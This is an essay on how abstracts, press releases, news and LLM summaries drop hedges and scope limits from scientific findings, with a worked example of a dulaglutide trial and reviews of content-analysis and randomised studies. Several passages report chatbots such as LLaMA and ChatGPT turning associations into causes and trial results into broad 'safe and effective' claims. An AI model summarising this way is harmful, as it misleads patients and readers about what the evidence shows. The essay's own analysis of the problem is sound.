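# How summaries of scientific findings lose caveats and overgeneralize

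## What caveats do and how a summary can lose them

Scientific papers report findings with limits attached. A paper might report that a drug lowered blood sugar in one group of patients, at one dose, over a few months, or that two habits went together in a survey that didn't show whether one caused the other. Most people learn of a finding only from an abstract, a press release, a news story, a briefing or, increasingly, a few sentences from a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes by predicting likely words. All of these are shorter than the text they summarize, and the words that set the limits are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. The claim that remains can be broader or more certain than the one the researchers made.

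A caveat is any statement that limits what a reader may conclude. Some caveats are hedges, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly", which lower the certainty of a claim. Others are scope qualifiers, which limit a claim to the people, conditions, dose, period or version the researchers tested. A paper's list of its own weaknesses is also a caveat. A summary overgeneralizes when its claim is broader than the source's, and inflates certainty when it states the claim more firmly than the source does.

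### What a qualifier can limit

Certainty and population are easy to confuse, but a summary can keep a caveat about one and lose a caveat about the other. In *Accommodating Science*, Fahnestock (1986) compared research papers with popular articles on the same work. In one pair, a team had found the same mutation in a bladder cancer patient's tumour and in his healthy cells, and thought it "tempting to speculate" about a link between the mutation and the tumour. They added that they did not know how common the mutation was in other bladder tumours. The magazine *Science83* reported that people may inherit genes that predispose them to some types of cancer. It kept the uncertainty by using "may", but generalized from one patient to people in general.

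When a paper reports an effect size, readers can check a word like "strong" against it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 LLM summaries with their source texts. In one pair they print, the original abstract describes a "strong" effect of climate disinformation on participants' beliefs and gives its size as −0.16. ChatGPT-4 wrote that disinformation "significantly undermines" people's beliefs and omitted the figure, so readers of the summary can't judge how large the effect was.

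The choice of verb can determine whether a sentence reports a correlation or a cause. One team wrote that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The team's wording left open the possibility that other differences between the women explained the lower risk. Researchers sometimes state this limit explicitly, as in a 1984 paper on hormone responses in homosexual and heterosexual men that warned readers not to infer a causal relation. The popular notice that Fahnestock compared with it omitted the warning and reported the lead author's belief that biological factors may predispose someone to homosexuality.

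Limits of time can be explicit ("within 90 days") or implied by the tense of the verb. Changing "was" to "is" extends a result from the people in the study to similar people now. Peters and Chin-Yee count this change alone as a broadening, which is defensible but includes some very mild cases. For example, DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery and cancer changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" but did not change the patients, the comparison or the outcome.

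A summary can also turn a finding into advice. Researchers may deliberately withhold a recommendation because advice depends on matters that a trial need not settle, such as the alternatives and their costs. Where researchers already lean towards advice, a summary can make it stronger. One team wrote that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, this became a statement that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach", which added a preference over other diets.

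A writer can drop several of these limits at once by using a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Statins reduce cardiovascular events." "Many statins reduce cardiovascular events" is not a generic, because "many" is a quantifier. Generics are ambiguous because a sentence like "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean that some, many or all people do, and laypeople tend to read such sentences more broadly than most scientists do. Generics are also hard to refute, since someone can still maintain that "children like sweets" no matter how many children don't.

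### A worked example: dulaglutide

Dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes, is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a type of drug that promotes insulin secretion and reduces appetite. In 2022, Silva Arslanian and colleagues published a trial of it in 154 young people with type 2 diabetes. They concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than placebo through 26 weeks, whether or not participants were also taking metformin, a common diabetes drug, or a slow-acting insulin. The treatment had no effect on body-mass index. The summary that Peters and Chin-Yee obtained from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B describes dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes.

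Five phrases disappeared on the way, and each had ruled something out.

- "0.75 or 1.5 mg" ruled out claims about other doses. Doctors have tested 3.0 mg and more in adults, according to the review *GLP−1 receptor agonists for the treatment of obesity*.
- "Superior to placebo" ruled out the claim that dulaglutide beats or matches another drug. That takes a different trial, such as the one in adults that set it against liraglutide, a daily injection of the same class.
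- "Through 26 weeks" ruled out claims about lasting control. In an earlier trial more than half of the young people on metformin lost control of their blood sugar within a median of 11.5 months, as Arslanian explains in MDedge's *Weekly dulaglutide promising in youth with type 2 diabetes* (2022). A drug that faded at that pace could still look good after six months.
- "With or without metformin or basal insulin" ruled out reading the result as a test of dulaglutide on its own. Participants could stay on both medicines, *Pediatric diabetes update* notes, as long as the doses stayed within 15 percent.
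- "Without an effect on BMI" ruled out weight loss. In one adult trial patients had lost 2.29 kg after 26 weeks on the higher of the two doses and 1.36 kg on the lower. Anyone who knows this class of drugs from its use against obesity would expect the same in teenagers.

The summary did keep the age group, as "youths". But the trial admitted only young people above the 85th percentile for BMI and within a set range of blood sugar, and both the summary and the researchers' own concluding sentence omit those limits. They also omit the size of the effect. The review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 51 percent of those on dulaglutide reached the target for long-term blood sugar, compared with 14 percent on placebo. A summarizer who works from the last sentence of an abstract starts with a text that has already lost much of the detail.

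LLaMA's output describes the drug as "safe", but the concluding sentence doesn't mention safety. Elsewhere, the trial team reported that nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more frequent on the drug, though mostly mild and short-lived, and that its safety profile matched the one in adults. LLaMA's output replaces the team's comparison with an overall judgement.

The American Diabetes Association's press release on this trial, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, kept the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo, the other medicines and the BMI result. It also quoted Arslanian calling the findings "a potential breakthrough". She told a reporter from a trade outlet, "This is a breakthrough". In the journal article, she and her colleagues had written that the effects "appear to be potentially promising", which MDedge shortened to "promising" in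 its headline. Scientists may speak more firmly to the press than they write for their peers, so a news writer can report their words accurately and still make a stronger claim than the paper does.

### Deletion, substitution and selection

The simplest way to lose a caveat is to delete it. In a 1982 paper on a tropical bee that eats carrion, a biologist wrote that the bees "appear to" break flesh down with a secretion. He also wrote that tagged bees kept returning to a carcass all day, "suggesting" that they passed food to other workers in the nest. Both hedges marked inferences from what he had seen at the carcass. Fahnestock shows that the popular notice in *Science82* dropped both and stated that the bees coat the flesh with an enzyme, fly home and feed their fellow workers.

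Even a verbatim quotation can lose a caveat. In 1980 the Johns Hopkins psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley reported that their searches for mathematically gifted children had found far more boys than girls. They wrote that they "favor the hypothesis" that superior male ability lay behind the differences in achievement, and added that their data fitted "numerous alternative hypotheses". *Newsweek* quoted the hypothesis starting just after the words "favor the hypothesis" and labelled it their conclusion.

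Substitution replaces a limiting expression with a stronger or more flattering one. The standard case is replacing "was associated with" with "lowers". A smaller one appears in Healio's trade report on the trial, *Dulaglutide improves HbA1c for youths with type 2 diabetes* (2022), whose headline ends "without rise in BMI". The article's text is "without a significant change in BMI", which is closer to the trial. This class of drugs makes adults lose weight, so no change is mildly disappointing, but the headline makes it sound like a harm avoided.

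A summary can also lose a caveat by leaving it out, without changing any of the statements it keeps. The geneticists who found that cheetahs are remarkably alike in their blood proteins took care to mention that elephant seals, moose, polar bears and Yellowstone elk also show low variation. A popular account left those animals out and compared cheetahs with specially bred laboratory mice. The writer "is not telling an untruth", as Fahnestock puts it, but has picked what makes the animal seem marvellous. *Newsweek* went further with the mathematics study, reporting the scores of a group of eighth-graders that Benbow and Stanley had deliberately left out of their account of the most extreme results because it numbered only 22.

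How a summary loses a caveat affects how easily a checker can catch the loss. A checker can find a missing hedge by comparing the summary's sentence with the source's and looking for the words. Catching a substituted verb also requires understanding how the two verbs differ in meaning. When a summary leaves out the statement that contains the caveat, comparing sentences won't reveal the loss, because every statement in the summary has a match in the source. The checker has to read the whole source to know what was left out.

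### Faithful claims and warranted claims

LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide would probably pass a fact-check, because the drug did improve blood sugar and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it for patients aged ten and older. But the sentence is too broad. It would lead a reader to believe things about dose, duration and rival treatments that the trial gave no evidence for.

A claim is faithful when it matches its source in content, scope and certainty, and warranted when the evidence supports it. The dulaglutide sentence may be warranted if we count the regulator's judgement and whatever else doctors know about the drug, but it is not faithful to the trial team's conclusion.

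Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization bias in science*, argue that scientists generalize beyond their samples automatically, often without noticing and without enough evidence. If they are right, many papers already contain conclusions that are too broad, and even a faithful summary will repeat them.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the source text and did not assess whether the source's claims were warranted. That seems the right choice, because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the researchers concluded, and checking a summary against its source is feasible, while re-evaluating every study is not. However, a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a summary's claims are true. Peters and Chin-Yee also grant that generalizing is a normal part of science, and that members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now,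 not just what happened to the participants.

A summary also cannot keep every caveat. Albert Einstein, in a 1948 foreword that Fahnestock quotes, described two ways for popular science to fail: hide the core of the problem and give readers an illusion of understanding, or explain it like an expert and lose them. A summary that kept every qualifier would be close to the paper itself. Which qualifiers it can drop depends on what the reader will use it for. A doctor about to prescribe the drug alone needs the rule about stable insulin doses, but someone skimming the news does not. Omissions do damage when they let a reader draw a conclusion that the source had ruled out.

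### How hedges fall away as claims become facts

Sociologists noticed qualifiers disappearing within science before anyone studied this in chatbots. In the 1970s the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which he wrote with the English sociologist Steve Woolgar, sorts the statements they found in papers and conversations by how fact-like they were. Conjectures, which appear at the end of papers or in private talk, are the least fact-like. Claims whose wording draws attention to the state of the evidence come next, followed by assertions with a lighter qualification, often just a reference, and then by the unqualified statements of textbooks. The most fact-like statements are so familiar that nobody in the laboratory mentions them unless a newcomer asks.

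A claim moves up this scale by losing its modalities, their term for the words that qualify a statement. "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" becomes "The structure of GH.RH is X". They say laboratories work towards this, trying to get colleagues to drop the qualifications and borrow the claim as established. They followed one paper on a hormone through the 53 papers that cited it between 1974 and 1977. By their count, 31 simply borrowed its conclusion as a fact, four added new supporting data, and one raised doubts about a measurement.

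A missing hedge doesn't prove an error, because scientific claims are supposed to become more certain as other people test them. But a summary can make a claim sound more certain without any new evidence. The counts from the hormone paper suggest that scientists sometimes do this too, since far more of them used the conclusion than tested it.

Latour and Woolgar were wary of inferring too much from a statement's wording. A reference after a claim can weaken it by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or strengthen it by showing that somebody did. Fahnestock applied their scale to the magazine articles she studied, but worried that it gave her analysis a "specious rigor". When Watson and Crick wrote in 1953 that it had "not escaped our notice" that their model of DNA suggested a copying mechanism, hardly any reader of *Nature* took the understatement at face value. Counting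 hedges is therefore a rough measure of how much certainty a text conveys, and a worse one when the readers are experts who know how to discount them.

She attributed the missing hedges to a change of genre. In a research paper, scientists argue that something happened to readers who may attack the claim, so they protect themselves with qualifications. A popular article is meant to celebrate a discovery, which is hard to do when the discovery may not be real. She found that such articles appeal mainly to wonder and practical use, and both appeals are stronger when the claim is firmer.

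She also borrowed from ancient legal rhetoric, which put the questions in a dispute in order: whether the thing happened, what it was, how good or bad it was, and what to do about it. Researchers mostly argue about the first question, while journalists tend to treat it as settled and move on to the others. *Time*'s article on the mathematics study affirmed male superiority in its first sentence, asked for the reason in the second, and ended with how girls should be helped to accept it. She thought readers would move from the first question to the last on their own, even after reading a popular version with almost no distortion. If she was right, careful wording can keep a summary from giving advice that its source did not give, but readers will still supply their own.

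Fahnestock picked her pairs by hand and called the study preliminary, so it shows how hedges disappear but not how often. She didn't think the problem was limited to journalism. Selling condensed information was a growing business in the 1980s, and she suspected that "even abstracts and summaries may distort an original in critical ways".

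## Content analyses of papers, press releases and news

Researchers use content analysis to measure how often claims grow stronger between a paper and the news. They collect a large sample of texts and write a set of rules, which trained readers called coders apply to every text. For science news, the useful sample has three kinds of text for each finding: the journal article, the press release that a university or journal issued about it, and the news stories that followed. Coders who score the same claim in all three can see at which step it grew stronger.

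*Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) examined 130 news stories about treatments and found spin in 88 percent of them. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results support. The study did not determine whether journalists had added the spin or taken it from the scientific articles, which researchers can't tell from the news stories alone.

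### University press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal article behind each release and 668 news stories about the same work. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it made a stronger statement than the article did, and they looked for exaggeration in three areas.

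Coders rated advice on a four-level scale: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the public (usually doctors), and explicit advice to the public, such as "Children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water."

The analysis of causal claims covered only studies that had observed people without intervening, and it used a seven-level scale. The lowest level is for texts that don't mention a relationship, and the next is for texts that deny one. The other five levels, from weakest to strongest, are for statements such as wine "is associated with", "is linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases" cancer. Coders scored the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, because the main claim comes first in news, and compared them with the journal article's abstract and discussion.

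For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, the coders checked whether the main statement read as if it were about people. Each set of texts took three to four hours to code. A second coder recoded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 91 percent of it.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases with it | Share of news with it, if the release had it | Share of news with it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
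|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal or cell research applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The figures for causal claims come from 182 press releases. In 60 of them (33 percent), the main claim was more causal than anything in the article's abstract or discussion. News outlets covered 34 of those 60 and 61 of the other 122. Of the 92 stories based on the 34 exaggerated releases, 81 percent also exaggerated the causal claim, compared with 18 percent of the 169 stories based on the 61 others. The odds of exaggeration were therefore about 4.3 (81 to 19) after an exaggerated release and about 0.22 (18 to 82) after the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 20. In terms of probability, exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely after an exaggerated release, not 20 times.

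The same percentages amount to about 75 exaggerated stories that followed exaggerated releases and about 30 that followed other releases. In roughly seven out of ten exaggerated stories, the release had therefore already gone beyond the paper. The counts are approximate because Sumner and colleagues adjusted the percentages for stories that shared a release.

Sumner and colleagues held scientists mostly responsible for the exaggeration, since universities rarely send out a release without the researchers' approval. They also questioned whether exaggeration brings more news coverage, which is the obvious motive for it. Outlets covered 57 percent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50 percent of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 9 percentage points less coverage for exaggerated releases to 22 points more, so the study could have missed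 a moderate benefit. The releases also described different papers, and press officers may have exaggerated more when the findings were dull, which could hide a benefit.

The link between releases and news is only a correlation. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a paper because its subject is appealing. However, many journalists clearly work from the release. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, re-examined the UK stories and found that 64 percent copied a quotation from the release. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial in which they changed releases and measured the effect on the news.

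### What outside experts add

Bossema and colleagues asked whether readers could recognize a careful story by its sources. They combined the UK stories with 185 Dutch ones from 2015 and used a five-level version of the causal scale. Causal claims went beyond the journal article in 28 percent of stories without a new quotation from an independent expert and 13 percent of those with one.

Stories with any quotation that the journalist hadn't taken from the press release were exaggerated about as often as stories without one (28 versus 26 percent). Most of the new quotations in the UK stories came from the papers' own authors, who typically summarized the findings or stressed their importance. An author can still correct an exaggerated claim when a reporter asks. A Dutch press release and several news reports claimed that creative jobs protect against Parkinson's disease, until one of the researchers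 told the newspaper *De Volkskrant* that cause and effect might be the other way around.

The result for independent experts is plausible but based on little data. Only 46 of the stories quoted one, and six of those exaggerated. Journalists who contact independent experts may also already be more careful.

### Journal press releases and their caveats

Journals also issue press releases, often with less involvement from the researchers. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, applied the same coding to 534 releases from *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science*, *Nature* and four of *Nature*'s sister journals, along with 582 news stories. Journals exaggerated less often than universities had, with 23 percent of the relevant releases exaggerating advice and 21 percent exaggerating causal claims. This counts against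 scientists' common belief that authors restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that elite journals feel less pressure to compete for attention because they are few and journalists already cover them regularly.

Exaggerated causal claims in the news were again strongly linked to exaggerated causal claims in press releases. They appeared in 80 percent of stories when the release contained them, compared with 26 percent when it did not. For exaggerated advice, the gap was smaller, at 46 and 25 percent.

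The figures on coverage are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that exaggeration brings no extra news. Releases with exaggerated advice got coverage less often than others (34 percent against 53), but releases with exaggerated causal claims got it more often (66 percent against 49). The confidence interval for the second difference, −1 to 35 points, only just includes zero.

Press officers also worry that a caveat will put journalists off, or that journalists will cut it anyway. Caveats were so rare that Sumner and colleagues pooled the university and journal samples to study them. Of 428 releases on correlational research, 62 (14 percent) had a caveat about cause, such as "We still need more research to clarify whether vitamin D directly prevents bowel cancer".

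Outlets covered 63 percent of the releases with such a caveat and 47 percent of those without. The figures for caveats about advice were 48 and 56 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures show no sign that caveats reduce coverage, though press officers may have included them mainly when they already expected interest.

News stories were also more likely to include a caveat about cause when the press release had one (46 percent, compared with 10 percent when it didn't). The paper's results section gives the odds ratio as 7.6, which fits these percentages, but its abstract gives 9.5.

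When a press release included a caveat, more than half of the news stories based on it still had none. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, about 80 percent of the stories did too. The real imbalance may be larger, because coders searched whole stories for caveats but only the openings for causal claims, which should have made caveats easier to find. Sumner and colleagues also found no association between caveats and exaggeration, so readers couldn't take a caveat as a sign of a careful release. A release could overstate the cause in its headline and add the caveat several paragraphs later.

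### Replications and changes to the scale

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the university study with 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every text. The results for causal claims hardly changed. Exaggerated causal claims appeared in 27 percent of releases, in 82 percent of the news stories that followed those releases, and in 16 percent of the stories that followed other releases.

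For research on animals and cells, news was still exaggerated more often when the press release was (72 percent against 9), but the share of exaggerated releases had dropped from 36 to 21 percent. Researchers and press officers had told the team that they left animals out of releases partly to avoid identifying animal laboratories. In 2014 most of these universities signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which committed them to mentioning animal research in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the drop. If so, some of the releases that coders had counted as exaggerated had left out animals to avoid identifying laboratories, rather than to overstate the findings.

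The result for advice did not replicate. News stories exaggerated advice in 49 percent of cases when the press release did and in 60 percent when it did not. The coding rule may explain this. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, many journalists will warn readers not to eat too much. The rule was meant to catch advice to eat more chocolate, but coders also had to count that warning as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper.

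Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues, which found the same strong link between releases and news in 129 releases from 2015. But the exaggerated Dutch releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage as the rest, so even if British press officers gain nothing by exaggerating, those elsewhere might.

Overstatement can also be far less common. *Reporting health services research to a broader public* compares 156 texts for general readers with the scientific publications behind them. Only four texts contained possible causal claims that the publication lacked, and three generalized beyond the setting of the research. Competition for headlines may partly explain the high rates in UK health news.

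Measured rates of overstatement also depend on how finely the coders divide the scale. Adams and colleagues found in an experiment that readers don't consistently rank "might increase" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with". When they reanalyzed the 2011 releases and counted only "can cause" and outright causal statements as overstatements, the rate fell from 33 to 19 percent, but overstatement in releases was still associated with overstatement in the news. Researchers have not settled on one scale. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, a study of 61 releases about the brain disease chronic traumatic encephalopathy, still scores "conditional" wording above "associative" wording.

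All these scales miss many of the caveats a summary can lose. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) adds separate codes for certainty, generalization and sensational language. In one of its examples of generalization, a report extends a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everyone with diabetes. The causal and animal scales would have missed all five phrases that LLaMA dropped from the dulaglutide conclusion, because that study was an experiment on people. The percentages from press releases therefore cover only a few kinds of loss, and others may be just as common.

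### Did the publicity change anything?

The 2014 study drew a lot of attention from press officers. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) checked whether causal overstatement fell afterwards. They compared releases from January to June 2014 with releases from the same months of 2015, just after the study came out. They used the stricter scale, left out papers that already made causal claims, and removed references to the year so that coders wouldn't know which period a text came from.

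The share of releases with a causal overstatement fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the comparison rests on 98 releases and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 6.97, where 1 would mean no change. The rate in 2011 had been 19 percent on a similar scale, so 2014 may have been a bad year. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge in the text that chance or other changes could explain the fall, though readers could easily take "following" in the paper's title to mean "because of".

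Overstatement in the news fell from 30 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2015, a drop that was not statistically significant. A larger drop would have been surprising. About 70 percent of stories overstate causation when the press release does, and about 15 percent do when it does not. The share of releases that overstated causation fell from 28 to 13 percent. If the releases are responsible for the difference between stories, the expected rate in the news falls from about 30 percent (0.70 × 28 + 0.15 × 72) to about 22 percent (0.70 × 13 + 0.15 × 87). Halving the overstatement in press releases would therefore remove only about a quarter of it from the news.

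### Overstatement in the papers themselves

A study that uses the journal article as its standard can't detect overstatement already in the article. If a press officer copied an overstated causal claim word for word, the study wouldn't count it as exaggerated. Such studies could miss a lot of overstatement, since Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40 percent of the 168 correlational papers in their 2014 and 2015 sample made causal claims.

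Randomised trials make it possible to check a paper's claims against its own results. Before a trial starts, researchers normally choose a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. If the difference between the groups on that outcome is not statistically significant, the trial hasn't shown that the treatment works. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, checked 72 such trials from December 2006 for spin, which here meant stressing a benefit despite the non-significant result or distracting readers from it.

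Spin appeared in the conclusions of 58 percent of the abstracts. In the main text, 29 percent of the results sections had spin, as did 43 percent of the discussions and 50 percent of the conclusions. Spin was therefore more common where researchers interpret their numbers than where they report them, and it was most common in the abstracts' conclusions, which a hurried reader is most likely to see. The problem does not seem confined to papers from 2006. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes.

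In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues compared 70 press releases on randomised trials with the trials' abstracts, whether or not the results were significant. They found spin in 40 percent of the abstracts' conclusions and 47 percent of the releases. The release had spin in 26 of the 28 cases where the abstract did, and in 7 of the 42 where the abstract had none.

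Of these trials, 41 also had news coverage. Seventeen of the 41 abstracts contained spin, and in 16 of those cases both the press release and the news repeated it. Of the 24 press releases for abstracts without spin, only 3 introduced it, and the news repeated it each time.

They also tested how spin affects readers' judgement. For each treatment, one pair of assessors rated the benefit from the full article and another pair rated it from the press release, without seeing the other text. The assessors judged 54 percent of the treatments beneficial from the articles and 79 percent from the releases. Those who read the releases overestimated the benefit for 48 percent of the releases with spin and 8 percent of those without. Identifying spin takes judgement, though, and the two coders agreed only moderately before they settled their differences (the average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond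 chance, was 0.56).

Sumner and colleagues traced most exaggeration to the press release, whereas Yavchitz and colleagues found most spin already in the abstract. Both findings can be right because the teams measured different things. Sumner's team counted only what a release added to the paper, while Yavchitz's team counted spin wherever it appeared. Press offices add some overstatement and pass on a good deal more that the researchers wrote themselves.

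### Judging claims against the evidence

In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited 21 reviewers trained in causal inference to assess whether causal claims were warranted by the studies behind them. The reviewers assessed the 50 health studies with the most-shared news coverage on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and 64 media articles about them. Two people reviewed each study separately, and a third made the final decision.

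Bossema and colleagues cite the main result of Haber and colleagues as showing that 34 percent of the academic studies and 48 percent of the media articles overstated the causal evidence. The 14-point difference can't safely be attributed to journalists, because the paper is unclear about what the 48 percent measures. In the abstract, Haber and colleagues describe it as the share of media articles whose language was too strong for the evidence, but in the results section they describe it as the share whose language was too strong compared with the academic study.

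A separate comparison in the same paper is easier to interpret. Reviewers rated the strength of the causal language in each text, and 55 percent of the media articles used stronger language than the study they covered. Another 39 percent used equally strong language, and 6 percent used weaker language. The sample includes only the articles people shared most, which may favour striking claims, so these rates don't apply to health research or health news in general. Haber and colleagues warn readers about this and include a table of conclusions that should not be drawn from their work.

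Studies that compare texts do not assess the evidence itself. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that some papers may be too cautious, in which case a stronger press release could be justified. They think papers more often overstate their findings, because researchers under pressure to publish will usually have made the strongest claim they can defend. If so, the study's figures underestimate how much of what reaches the public is unwarranted.

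Coders also judge a claim's wording, not the harm it does. The chocolate warning counted as an exaggeration but probably hurt nobody. Haber and colleagues recount a far more damaging case, in which British news outlets reported on two studies that suggested high rates of side effects from statins, and an estimated 200,000 patients temporarily stopped taking the drugs. Both research teams later retracted those conclusions and said they had overstated the causal evidence. A journalist who had repeated the two papers word for word would not have exaggerated by the press-release studies' definition.

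## Randomised trials and reader experiments on caveats

A randomised trial can show whether exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news, which content analyses can't. Researchers choose at random which releases get careful wording, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers have also randomly assigned readers to a careful text or an overstated one, then compared what they believed.

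### Changing the press release

*Claims of causality in health news* describes a trial in which nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders sent Adams's team their health releases shortly before issuing them. The team randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. In one group, they suggested changing the headline and main claim to match the type of study, using "may increase" or "is associated with" for an observational study, for example, and "increases" or "can increase" for an experiment. In another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. For an observational study of wine and cancer, the sentence would warn readers not to conclude that wine had caused the extra risk. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". Matching the wording to the evidence could make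 claims about experiments firmer, but 73 percent of the releases covered observational research.

The press offices could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Of the 144 releases assigned to have their claims matched, 55 already matched and 30 made no causal claim. The team suggested changes to the other 59, and the press offices adopted 35. They adopted 9 of the 22 changes suggested for headlines. They accepted the extra sentence in 66 of 111 cases, and another 48 releases already had one.

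The trial compared releases that hardly differed in caution, because many control releases were careful without prompting. Among releases on observational research, 91 percent of main claims were suitably cautious in the groups assigned to matching, compared with 82 percent in the other groups.

With so much overlap, the results depend heavily on the method of analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis compares releases by their randomly assigned group, regardless of what the press office did afterwards. It keeps the benefit of randomisation but underestimates the effect of wording when offices reject suggestions or control releases are already careful. An as-treated analysis compares releases by the wording that journalists actually received. It is more sensitive but shows only a correlation, because releases with careful wording may differ in other ways. Adams and colleagues did both analyses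 on 2,257 news stories, which they coded without knowing each release's group.

| Outcome | Intention to treat: groups with the suggestion vs groups without | As treated: releases with the wording vs releases without |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matches the evidence | 56% vs 52% | 60% vs 32% |
| Main claim in the news matches the evidence | 62% vs 60% | 67% vs 39% |
| News comments on whether the study can show cause | 15% vs 10% | 20% vs under 1% |
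| Release with matched wording gets any coverage | 55% vs 55% | 60% vs 58% |
| Release with the extra sentence gets any coverage | 53% vs 56% | 66% vs 52% |

The four-point rise in matched headlines is the only statistically significant intention-to-treat result, and it is fragile. Press offices changed only nine headlines because of the trial. When the team suggested matched claims alone, 49 percent of news headlines matched the evidence, slightly below the 52 percent for controls. The whole rise came from releases assigned to both changes, where 62 percent matched.

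The result for the extra sentence was not significant, but it is consistent with a real effect. About 40 percent of releases in the groups offered the sentence included one, compared with 17 percent in the other groups. The as-treated figures suggest that including the sentence raises the share of news stories that mention the issue from almost zero to 20 percent. If so, the 23-point gap between the groups of releases should produce a gap of about five points in the news, which is what the team found. When a release did include the sentence, four out of five stories still left the point out.

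Neither analysis found that matched wording significantly reduced coverage, though the paper's abstract reverses the two as-treated percentages. Releases that contained the extra caveat sentence got more coverage, but that comparison wasn't randomised. In the randomised comparison, coverage was three percentage points lower for releases offered the sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. But the offer raised the share of releases containing the sentence by only 23 percentage points, so if the three-point drop were real, coverage would have fallen by about 13 points among the releases that gained a caveat. *Claims of causality in health news* concludes that clear caveats are "unlikely to harm news interest", which is somewhat stronger than these figures support.

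The trial shows that press officers will accept caveats. In 2014 and 2015, under 10 percent of these offices' releases on observational research explicitly warned against inferring cause and effect. By the time of the trial, over 30 percent of their drafts did so before the team had suggested any changes. The offices that volunteered may already have been changing their habits.

### What overstated abstracts do to doctors

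Researchers have measured how common spin is far more often than they have tested its effects. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* covered 35 reports. Two of them examined how spin affects readers' interpretation, and only one of those was an experiment.

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used published abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. Each abstract had spin in its conclusion. The team rewrote every abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, with or without spin. Each clinician had published trials, worked on them or reviewed French grant applications.

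The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference of 0.71 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Clinicians who read the spun version also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still rated the treatment higher. Spin made no significant difference to how important they thought the study was, or to whether they wanted another trial.

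Because the rewriting affected every part of the abstracts, the experiment can't show whether the conclusions or the missing results misled people. Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, tested the effect of the conclusions alone. They took five abstracts with overstated conclusions, added any missing information about the primary outcome, and made a second version of each that differed only in having an accurate conclusion. Among 567 primary care physicians in Japan, ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by 0.07 points between the two versions (95 percent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42). The physicians rated the overstated conclusions about one point less valid than the accurate ones.

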